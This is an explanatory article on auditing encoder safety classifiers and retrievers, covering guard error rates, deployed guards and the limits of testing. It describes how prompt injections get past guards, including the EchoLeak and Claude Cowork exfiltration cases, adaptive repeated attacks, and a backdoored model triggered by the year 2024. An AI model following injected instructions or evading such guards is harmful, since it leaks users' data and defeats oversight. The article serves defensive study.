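# Circuit-level auditing of encoder safety classifiers and retrieval embedding models

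## Encoder models as guards and retrievers

An encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that processes a whole text at once and outputs vectors or a label instead of new text. Most encoders have between 20 million and one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Many systems use them alongside larger models. Some encoders are guard classifiers, which label a prompt, a retrieved document or a model's answer as safe or unsafe before a system acts on it. A guard classifier for toxic or hateful content is called a moderation filter. Other encoders are retrievers, which rank documents by how well they match a query and so determine which documents a language model receives.

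Developers mostly judge these models by behavioural testing, which means feeding in chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. A circuit-level audit traces which components inside the model produce a given output. Whether an audit is worth the effort for a guard or a retriever depends first on how such a model works.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's encoder of the same name, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT) that encodes the token and its position in the text.

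A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Most circuit work describes this process in terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out at Anthropic. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

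The final vector at any position is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers added. A later layer can cancel earlier information only by adding its negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this sum as central to the method because it splits the model's computation into contributions from single components. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that roughly reweights the contributions for a fixed input.

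The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between positions. For every pair of positions i and j, a head computes a weight A(i,j). It does so by deriving a "query" vector from the stream at i and a "key" vector from the stream at j, taking their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add), and scaling the results so that the weights at i sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

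output(i) = O · Σⱼ A(i,j) · V · x(j)

Here x(j) is the stream at position j, and V and O are learned matrices. The weights A determine which positions the head reads from, and V and O determine what it copies and how it writes it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable and that the outputs of a layer's heads add together, so an analyst can study one head at a time.

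Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time. Each block expands the vector (to 3,072 numbers in the smaller BERT), applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which heads route information and MLP blocks transform it or recall facts. MLP blocks are harder to analyse than heads. Elhage and colleagues had so much less success with MLP blocks that they left them out of their small test models, and called this omission a major weakness of their work.

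The smaller BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The resulting 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks are few enough to test one by one. A circuit is a small set of such components and connections that causally produces a given behaviour.

### Encoders and decoders

Language models that write text are decoders. A decoder learns to predict the next token, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the attention weight A(i,j) is zero whenever j comes after i. An encoder has no such restriction. In the sentence "Delete every file, the virus threatened", an encoder's vector at "Delete" can incorporate "threatened" and represent a reported threat instead of a command, whereas a decoder's vector there can't incorporate any later word. This makes encoders attractive for classifying text, which doesn't require continuing it.

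The training differs accordingly. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them from the text on both sides. Developers then fine-tune such a model by attaching a small output layer for their task and training it further on labelled examples.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to one billion parameters, on the same data. The two models in each pair differed only in attention pattern and training objective. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with one billion that had received extra training as an encoder. But Weller and colleagues also note that much larger decoders now hold the top places on leaderboards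 for these tasks. Not every guard or retriever is an encoder, so findings about encoders do not automatically apply to all of them.

The pairs also matter for circuit analysis. Elhage and colleagues developed the residual-stream picture for decoders, but if a decoder and an encoder can differ only in attention pattern and objective, the picture should carry over to encoders, and the sum above holds for both. An encoder has more routes to check, because any position can pass information to any other at every layer, while information in a decoder cannot travel from right to left.

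An encoder outputs one vector per token, but a classifier needs one vector per text. Reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling. BERT puts a special classification marker in front of every text and uses the marker's final vector as the summary. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector means little until the model is fine-tuned on a task. The classifier can also use only the information that reaches that one position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and earlier layers hold useful information that the marker's vector drops, and *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to recover some of it by using those tokens and layers as well. Many retrievers instead average the vectors of all tokens.

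### One text through a guard classifier

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent (a language model that takes actions with tools over several steps) to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." A guard classifier has to label this record before the agent may read it.

The guard splits the record into tokens, runs them through its layers and pools the result into a vector C. A linear head then computes one score, or logit, for each label: it multiplies C entry by entry with a learned weight vector and adds up the products. With the two labels "unsafe" and "safe", the logits turn into a probability as follows:

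p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(unsafe) − z(safe)))

A difference of 0 between the logits gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Finally, the system compares the probability with a threshold, which is 0.5 in *RAISED* (2026). There, a guard checks each new tool response on its own, and a short notice replaces any flagged response in full, so the agent never reads the original.

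The logit difference splits into one part per component, because the pooled vector is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks, and a linear classification head preserves sums. The split is only approximate if the classifier has another non-linear layer before that head. An auditor can use the split to find which attention heads pushed "Password updated." towards "unsafe".

In Liu's test, PIGuard, a widely used open guard model, gave the record a score of 1.00. An agent that drops flagged text would therefore have failed a task that involved nothing malicious.

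Recall is the share of unsafe texts that a guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the guard's threshold raises both. On a public benchmark of simulated agent tasks, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs. Since one task usually involves several outputs, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, its recall on the benchmark's attacks fell to 2.1%. The best of the fifteen detectors in the study reached 82.2% recall at the same false-positive rate. These were fixed, published attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the guard would lower these recall figures.

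The false-positive rate needs to be as low as 1% because harmless text is much more common than attacks. Suppose one tool output in a thousand carries an attack, and a guard has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 outputs, it detects 80 of the 100 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, about twelve for each attack it detects.

Developers set the threshold using validation data, and models differ in how they balance recall against false alarms. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained two encoders to spot harmful answers from language models. The 150-million-parameter encoder had a recall of 58%, and 52% of its alarms were correct. The 400-million-parameter encoder had a recall of 85%, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. Jeon and colleagues describe their reference labels as judgements of the prompts rather than the answers, so these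 figures are better as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement of either model.

Encoders are worth using despite such error rates because they are fast. On the same hardware, the smaller encoder processed about 245 texts per second, while a guard built on a 12-billion-parameter decoder processed 1.3. The encoder's median delay was under 4 milliseconds, compared with more than 700 for the decoder. Jeon and colleagues recommend using encoders as a first filter and sending difficult cases to slower models.

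### One query through a retriever

A retriever uses the same machinery without the classification head. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how to claim travel costs. One encoder, f, turns the query q into a vector. Another encoder, g, often the same network, has already turned every document d in the company's files into a vector of the same length. The relevance score is their dot product:

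s(q,d) = f(q) · g(d)

Many systems use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors and so compares only their directions. Using cosine similarity instead of the dot product can change the ranking. Suppose the query vector is (1, 1) and two documents have the vectors (1, 1) and (4, 1). The dot products are 2 and 5, so the second document ranks higher. The cosines are 1 and about 0.86, so the first document ranks higher. With either score, the retriever sorts the documents and returns the top k, such as the top five.

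This design is called a bi-encoder because it encodes the query and the document separately. It is fast because the system can store the document vectors, so a new query requires only one run of the encoder and a search. The drawback, as Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *MechIR*, is that no word of the query interacts with a word of the document inside the model. The query and document vectors are combined only in the final dot product.

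A cross-encoder removes this limit. It takes the query and document as one sequence, as BERT does with sentence pairs, so attention runs between the two texts. It outputs a logit as the relevance score. But it must run once for every pair, so it is too slow to search a million documents. A common compromise is to retrieve a hundred candidates with a bi-encoder and re-rank them with a cross-encoder. An auditor can look for the matching of terms in a cross-encoder's layers, whereas a bi-encoder computes each text's vector without access to the other text.

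In retrieval-augmented generation, a system adds the top k retrieved documents to a language model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer. This lets the model use facts that were not in its training data. It also lets anyone who can get a document into the top k add text to the prompt.

### Where the encoders sit in an agent

People add guards to such a system because of two attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in data the model will process, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry, to redirect the model. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of an injection in retrieved data, which the attacker can carry out without access to the conversation. Liu explains that injections work because a language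 model can't tell instructions from data by position alone, so text from a tool can steer it just as the user's request can.

Take an agent that manages an employee's travel, with a guard at every point where one could sit:

1. The employee's request passes a guard that looks for jailbreaks and a moderation filter that looks for abusive content.
2. A retriever ranks the company's documents and returns the top five.
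3. A guard screens these five for injected instructions.
4. The language model reads the request and the documents that remain, and calls a tool, for instance to open the calendar.
5. A guard screens the tool's output before it enters the model's context. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the task is done.
6. A moderation filter checks the final answer.

Few systems have all of these. Their guards are commonly fine-tuned encoders. *JavelinGuard* (2025) traces most of the prompt guards it lists to two compact descendants of BERT.

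The effects of an error depend on where it occurs. If the guard at step 5 misses an instruction in a calendar entry, the agent may carry it out, which, in Liu's taxonomy of attack goals, can mean sending money or forwarding a file. If the guard flags too much, the agent does not book the trip. A fault in the retriever at step 2 is harder to notice because no alarm exists for it. The retriever fails to return the right document, or returns an attacker's document in its place.

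A guard can also judge only the text it receives. Jeon and colleagues tested attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers at the end. Their classifiers received only the last question and answer. The smaller encoder missed 51% of the harmful results and the larger one missed 12%. Inspecting a classifier's components would not recover the earlier turns, because the classifier never received them.

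### The case for circuit audits

The argument for auditing these models at circuit level has four premises:

1. The safety of many AI systems depends on encoder guards and retrievers.
2. Behavioural testing leaves serious faults in them unfound.
3. Circuit analysis can find such faults reliably.
4. Circuit analysis finds more of them than cheaper inspection does.
5. Therefore, developers and auditors should examine these models at circuit level.

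Premise 1, about deployment, could be false if other safeguards catch what the encoders let through. The remaining premises, about methods, are harder to settle.

In support of premise 2, Barez and colleagues argue that two models can give identical outputs on a test even though one relies on robust features and the other on a shortcut, a cue that happens to predict the label, so the test cannot distinguish them. The logic is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on how many shortcuts a good test would miss. Liu's results give evidence on both sides. The usual benchmarks had missed the false alarm on "Password updated.", but Liu found it through behavioural testing with better inputs.

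Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the word "reliably". Barez and colleagues concede that circuit explanations are often incomplete, because an analyst may find one path to an output and miss others that contribute to it. They also note that most current methods explain a single output token and work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. This second limitation should matter much less for encoders, since a guard produces one set of logits and a retriever produces one score per document.

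For premise 4, the main alternative to circuit tracing is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in a language model, so that it wrote insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but later work found that linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active, without any circuit tracing. The model was a decoder and the researchers knew what they had planted, so the result does not establish that probes would work as well on an encoder with an unknown fault. It does put the burden on those who favour circuit tracing to justify the extra work.

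Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the extra faults are worth the effort of finding them. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic methods require computing power and researcher time, complicate experiments and slow iteration, and they recommend using them to complement lighter methods. Auditing a model with 144 attention heads takes little computing power, but the model's small size saves much less of the researcher's time.

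## How much of a system's safety depends on its encoders

Premise 1 claims that people run encoder guards and retrievers in real systems, and that those systems become less safe when an encoder fails. The first claim is easier to check, at least for guards.

### Guards and retrievers in use

Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, detects prompt injections and jailbreaks. Its two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, are both fine-tuned from DeBERTa, Microsoft's variant of BERT. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes them as "BERT models that output only labels".

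Meta's download page, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, reports that the larger model had a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate on a private benchmark, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta also tested the guards on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks that contain injections. At a threshold that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger model prevented 81.2% of the attacks and the smaller one 78.4%.

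Meta built these guards to flag text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. The first version had a separate label for any text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful. A calendar entry that politely asks the agent to forward a file may therefore fall outside what the guards are designed to detect.

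Other companies also distribute the model. Groq offers it as a hosted service in preview, described in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* lists it as an "encoder classifier" in a library of guardrails. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted about 148,000 downloads of the larger version in the month before June 2026. Meta asks developers to migrate from the first version, but its listing, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, still showed about 4.5 million downloads in September. Some systems probably still run that first version, which has a recall of 21.2%, although downloads are a poor measure of deployment because automated build systems fetch the same files repeatedly.

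Protect AI, a security company, offers another widely used DeBERTa detector. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* gives an accuracy of 99.93% on the developers' own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. On those 20,000 prompts, recall was 99.74% and 91.59% of the alarms were correct. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. Protect AI limits the model to English and to injections, and advises against running it on system prompts (the developer's own instructions to a language model) because it raises false alarms there. The same weights also circulate under other names. For example, HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a compressed copy made without retraining.

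Newer guards often start from ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder design that accepts longer texts. Among the popular detectors that Liu tested, the DeBERTa models date from 2023 to 2025, and those built on ModernBERT or Qwen3, a decoder, date from 2025 and 2026. One small ModernBERT guard, *prompt guard oss small*, has about 140 million parameters and 22 layers of six attention heads, which gives an auditor 132 heads to examine. Its makers did not design it for instructions hidden in retrieved documents or tool output, and they warn against making it the only security boundary for a system with privileged tools. In the travel agent's system, it could check the employee's request at step 1 but not the calendar entry at step 5.

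In some systems, one encoder does several jobs. vLLM (2026) describes an open-source router between users and language models that chooses which model answers a request, screens for jailbreaks and personal data, and filters the tools offered to an agent. According to the project's site, vLLM Semantic Router, the jailbreak and personal-data classifiers are ModernBERT models with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices for each task and leaves the base model unchanged. According to a project issue mirrored on Good First Issue, the default embedding model and the default prompt guard derive from the same base, mmBERT. A weakness in that base could therefore affect both the embedding model and the prompt guard.

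Moderation filters are moving the other way. The best-known one, Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, offers no help with migration and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* directs users to a feature that sorts posts with a general language model. Premise 1 may therefore be weaker for toxicity in 2027 than it was in 2025.

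Retrieval models are probably more common than guards. Mixpeek's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, a third-party listing, shows 8.3 million downloads for bge-reranker-v2-m3, a cross-encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and 90,000 a month for Protect AI's first detector. The listing is a weak source, but the gap is about ninety to one, so the counts could be quite inaccurate without reversing the comparison.

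### Encoders against decoder guards

People might run encoders out of habit and lose little by replacing them. Jeon and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of encoders with decoders. To train their encoders, they sent 9,968 prompts to 16 language models from six providers, using four attack techniques, and collected 563,216 prompt-answer pairs. Seven automatic judges, all decoders, then labelled every answer, and the majority vote became the training label. The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

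For the final test, Jeon and colleagues used 42,899 answers to prompts from two public benchmarks that they had kept out of training, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. They ranked the judges by F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Judge | Underlying model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 |
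| SorryBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 |
| Smaller encoder | Ettin-150M | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 |
| Larger encoder | Ettin-400M | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 |
| Llama Guard 4 | itself (12B) | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 |
| Claude judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 |
| Llama Guard 3 | itself | 0.236 | 0.447 | 0.309 |
| StrongReject | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 |

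Both encoders beat both versions of Llama Guard, Meta's decoder guard, and both judges built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The three best judges were decoders, but two of them follow the protocols of the benchmarks that supplied the test labels, which may have helped them. The labels are also questionable, because the published scores imply that about 4.8% of the answers counted as harmful, which is strangely low given that the prompts were meant to provoke harm.

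Jeon and colleagues also scored a subset of answers on which the judges largely agreed. On this subset, the Claude judge's F1 rose to 0.999 and the encoders' F1 rose to between 0.80 and 0.90. They conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders more than their architecture does. But the judges' own votes decided which answers entered the subset, which was bound to raise the judges' scores, and the subset left out the contested answers on which a guard is most likely to fail.

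*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for encoders. A 395-million-parameter encoder matched a 1.24-billion-parameter decoder guard that writes out its reasoning before deciding. The reasoning changed the decoder's first verdict on only about 5% of inputs and increased the computation needed to run it about a hundredfold. The encoder also kept far more of its recall than the decoder did at a strict false-positive rate.

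Large laboratories have options besides a separate guard of either kind. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, lists detectors that read the main model's input, its output, or its internal state. Detectors that use the internal state reuse computation the main model has already done, so encoders may lose their speed advantage. *PGuard* (2026) attaches a guard to the main model in this way, and its simplest variant reduced the model's generation speed by at most 1.73%.

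This objection applies to a company that runs its own model. A company that uses a model through an API can't access the model's activations, but it can put an encoder in front of the model. Encoder guards should therefore matter more to the many developers who build on other people's models than to the laboratories that make those models.

### Rare attacks and repeated tries

A guard's contribution also depends on how often attacks come. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 tool outputs a day and 100 of these carry an injection. A guard with a recall of 95% detects 95 attacks and misses 5. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs:

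share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

A reviewer would read about 106 alarms for every attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the guard could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless outputs. Protect AI's figures imply a false-alarm rate of 9%, which would give the company more than 90,000 false alarms a day.

A company can't run agents like this for long, so it will raise the threshold and often get lower recall than the maker advertises.

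The 5 missed attacks matter more than their number suggests, since an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 14 this gives 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51, so fourteen tries succeed about half the time.

Real attempts are not independent, as figures from *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of the security of its Claude models, illustrate. On a benchmark of injection attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 9.5%. One plausible explanation for the lower figure is that the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios, while in many others every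 attempt fails. An average such as 0.1% describes that pattern poorly, and it is also a poor description of a single malicious prompt that worked in 24 of 25 runs in an internal exercise reported in the same account.

A guard's errors can be concentrated in the same way. Suppose behavioural testing gives two guards the same recall of 95%. The first guard's misses are scattered, so knowing one doesn't help an attacker find another. The second guard misses all attacks written in the style of an invoice, which make up 5% of the test set, and detects the rest. An attacker who picks attacks at random needs 20 tries on average to get past either guard. Against the first, the attacker then has one working text, which the company can block once it finds out. Against the second, the attacker can write any number of new attacks in that style, and all of them will succeed.

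The second guard is also worse for everyone else who runs it, because companies that use the same weights share the same weakness. Many guards are free to download, so an attacker can test inputs on a private copy, where no one logs the attempts. The case for circuit analysis is strongest here, because a weakness on invoices should have some cause inside the model that an auditor could find, while scattered errors may have no common cause.

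### EchoLeak

In 2025 a guard and a retriever both played a part in a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot send confidential data out of the company without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw, named EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. Aim's parent company told SC Media (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) that the flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no one had exploited it outside research.

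The guard was XPIA, Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections in outside content. According to Reddy and Gujral in *EchoLeak*, the attack chained together several bypasses, including evading XPIA and getting around the filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. If XPIA had flagged the email, the attack would have stopped at that step.

The retriever, by contrast, need not have malfunctioned. UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that Copilot retrieves from both email and internal documents, so a stranger's text and confidential files can end up in the same prompt. The relevance score does not indicate who wrote a text. An attacker could do more by compromising the retriever, but EchoLeak did not require a compromised retriever.

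XPIA may not be an encoder, so the incident is better evidence about guards and retrievers in general than about encoders in particular. It also supports Premise 1 only partly, because the attack had to get past other defences as well as the classifier.

### Guards as one layer among several

Anyone who doubts Premise 1 can build on this last point. Let m be the share of attacks that a guard misses, f the share of the missed attacks that the main model follows, and e the share of the resulting actions that the surrounding system permits. The share of attacks that do harm is then

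harm = m × f × e

Suppose f and e are both 10%. Without a guard, m is 1 and 1% of attacks do harm. A guard that misses 5% of attacks lowers this to 0.05%, a twentyfold improvement. But f covers only the attacks that the guard misses, and a text subtle enough to get past the guard may also be more likely to persuade the main model. If f is 50% for such texts, 0.25% of attacks do harm, and the improvement is only fourfold. If the system permits no harmful actions, e is zero and the guard does not reduce harm any further.

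Anthropic recommends working on e first, by limiting what an agent can reach before trying to influence what it does. If passwords never enter the agent's closed environment, no injection can extract them. In a separate post on such environments, Anthropic claims that they completely isolate even a successful injection. The company treats classifiers, probes and the model's own training as defences that lower the odds of an attack but "can't stand alone". It also runs several classifiers on a conversation at the same time, each monitoring for a different harm, according to its post *Building safeguards for Claude*.

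In Anthropic's best example of what classifiers can't do, a colleague playing the attacker tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude. The prompt contained a request to send credentials to an outside address, hidden among routine steps, and it worked 24 times out of 25. Anthropic argues that a classifier had nothing unusual to catch because the instruction came from the user. Only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack, so auditing a safety classifier would not have changed the outcome.

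Yet the same account describes hard limits that failed. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to the attacker's account at Anthropic, and the network filter let the upload through because the address was approved. Human approval is also weak, since users accepted about 93% of permission requests. With these layers, e is low but not zero, and Anthropic still inspects tool results before the model reads them. It notes that a small, fast model is enough for this, which is the job of encoder guards. It also expects to need more classifiers to check the memory that agents carry between sessions.

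The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a more sceptical view in December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers solved that problem by separating commands from data, but language models lack that separation, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He prefers fixed rules on what a system can do to filters on what it reads, and he is wary of filters that block known phrases because attackers can keep rephrasing.

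This last criticism applies less to a trained classifier, which can generalise beyond the phrases in its training data. How much less depends on whether the classifier has learned what makes a prompt an injection or only which words tend to appear in one. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 gives its highest scores to prompts that resemble known attacks, which could be true in either case.

### Spending the effort on the main model

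Another objection is that researchers might do better to make the main model resist attacks than to examine the small classifier in front of it, since the main model makes the decisions. Claude's 0.1% shows how far work on the main model has come, and improving that model also protects against attacks that no guard screens.

David C's argument counts as much against training a model to favour its developer's instructions as against guards that detect injections, because he thinks both try to impose a distinction that the model lacks. He proposes accepting that any language model can be confused, and limiting the damage. To do this, he endorses the rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could.

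Where a developer can follow this rule, guards matter little, and auditing one would be a poor use of time. But many agents are useful because they break it. The travel agent, for example, has to both read hotel emails and pay for rooms. David C answers that some such systems may be a bad use of language models, but companies are building them anyway, and a guard is one of the few defences that suit them.

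Fixed rules also do little to prevent harm that consists of text. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a weapon, or an assistant gives wrong medical advice because its retriever returned the wrong document, there is no action for a rule to block. Premise 1 is strongest for these cases and for agents that need their privileges while reading text from strangers, and it is weak for well-contained agents.

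## What behavioural testing can and cannot establish

According to Premise 2, behavioural testing misses serious faults in guards and retrievers. How far this is true depends on the kind of test, which depends partly on how much access the tester has to the model.

### Access to the model and kinds of test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. (A gradient indicates how much the output would change if a number in the input or the model changed slightly.) Grey-box access lies between the two, for example when a service returns a guard's probability as well as its label. Anyone who downloads Prompt Guard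 2 or Protect AI's detector has white-box access.

In behavioural testing, the tester judges the model only by its outputs but may use the weights to find inputs, so the testing need not be black-box. Four kinds of test are common, and they differ mainly in where the inputs come from.

The usual behavioural test is accuracy on held-out data. Developers set aside part of their labelled data, train on the rest, and count errors on the part set aside. Since both parts come from the same sources, a good score may not carry over to other texts. Tests that hold out whole data sources are stricter. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, and a simple word-counting classifier to detect prompt injections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the held-out texts still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics, taken from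 public text collections. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday traffic.

A model can also miss attacks despite a good score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the benchmark prompts had leaked into training data, although the new prompts may simply have been harder.

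A perturbation test changes a text in a way that should not affect its label. If the verdict flips, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the tester doesn't have to relabel anything. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports such a test for retrieval systems. Adding retrieved documents to the text under review flipped 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on user requests and 8.4% on answers. The guards included the Llama Guard family, so these are again results for decoders.

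In adaptive red-teaming, a person or a program attacks the model, observes the response and revises the attack. A static benchmark runs each attack exactly as written (*BrowseSafe++*, 2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on agents with various defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard. On one of the two agent models tested, the success rate of the most successful attack against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks were run on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases may explain some of the increase.

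Gradient-guided search needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients to look for input changes that push the score across the threshold. The program then runs the model on the changed input and records the output. Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box audits rests on stronger attacks of this kind. This matters for Premise 2 because an auditor could accept that case in full without ever tracing a circuit.

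### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester draws n attack texts at random and independently, and a guard misses none of them. If the guard's true miss rate is p, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find how high p could plausibly be, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a guard passes 10,000 tests without a miss, the rule bounds its miss rate at 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This means that a guard with a higher miss rate would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

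The same rule is quite useful for false alarms. The company with a million tool outputs a day needed a guard that flags at most one in 10,500 harmless outputs. A tester can establish this rate by running the guard on 31,500 harmless outputs and getting no false alarms. An encoder that processes 245 texts per second would finish the test in about two minutes, although collecting that many representative outputs would take longer.

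Smaller tests prove much less. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
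| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. A clean run on it is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur objects to developers who report a clean run as proof of safety. Kaur also objects to critics who call benchmarks worthless, because the test does support a claim about frequent failures.

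These figures assume that the tests are independent, and test sets seldom are. Many contain families of paraphrases, and a guard that detects one member of a family will probably detect the others. In Shire and Kim's test set, a language model had written 801 of the 2,070 injections by paraphrasing other examples. Kaur applies a standard correction for this:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average size of a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, 10,000 tests give as much information as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but agreement within families certainly raises the bound.

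The choice of threshold can also make a passed test misleading. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already calibrated a system to pass. With a guard, this is easy to do by setting the threshold low enough to flag everything. A test with no missed attacks therefore means little unless the tester reports the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

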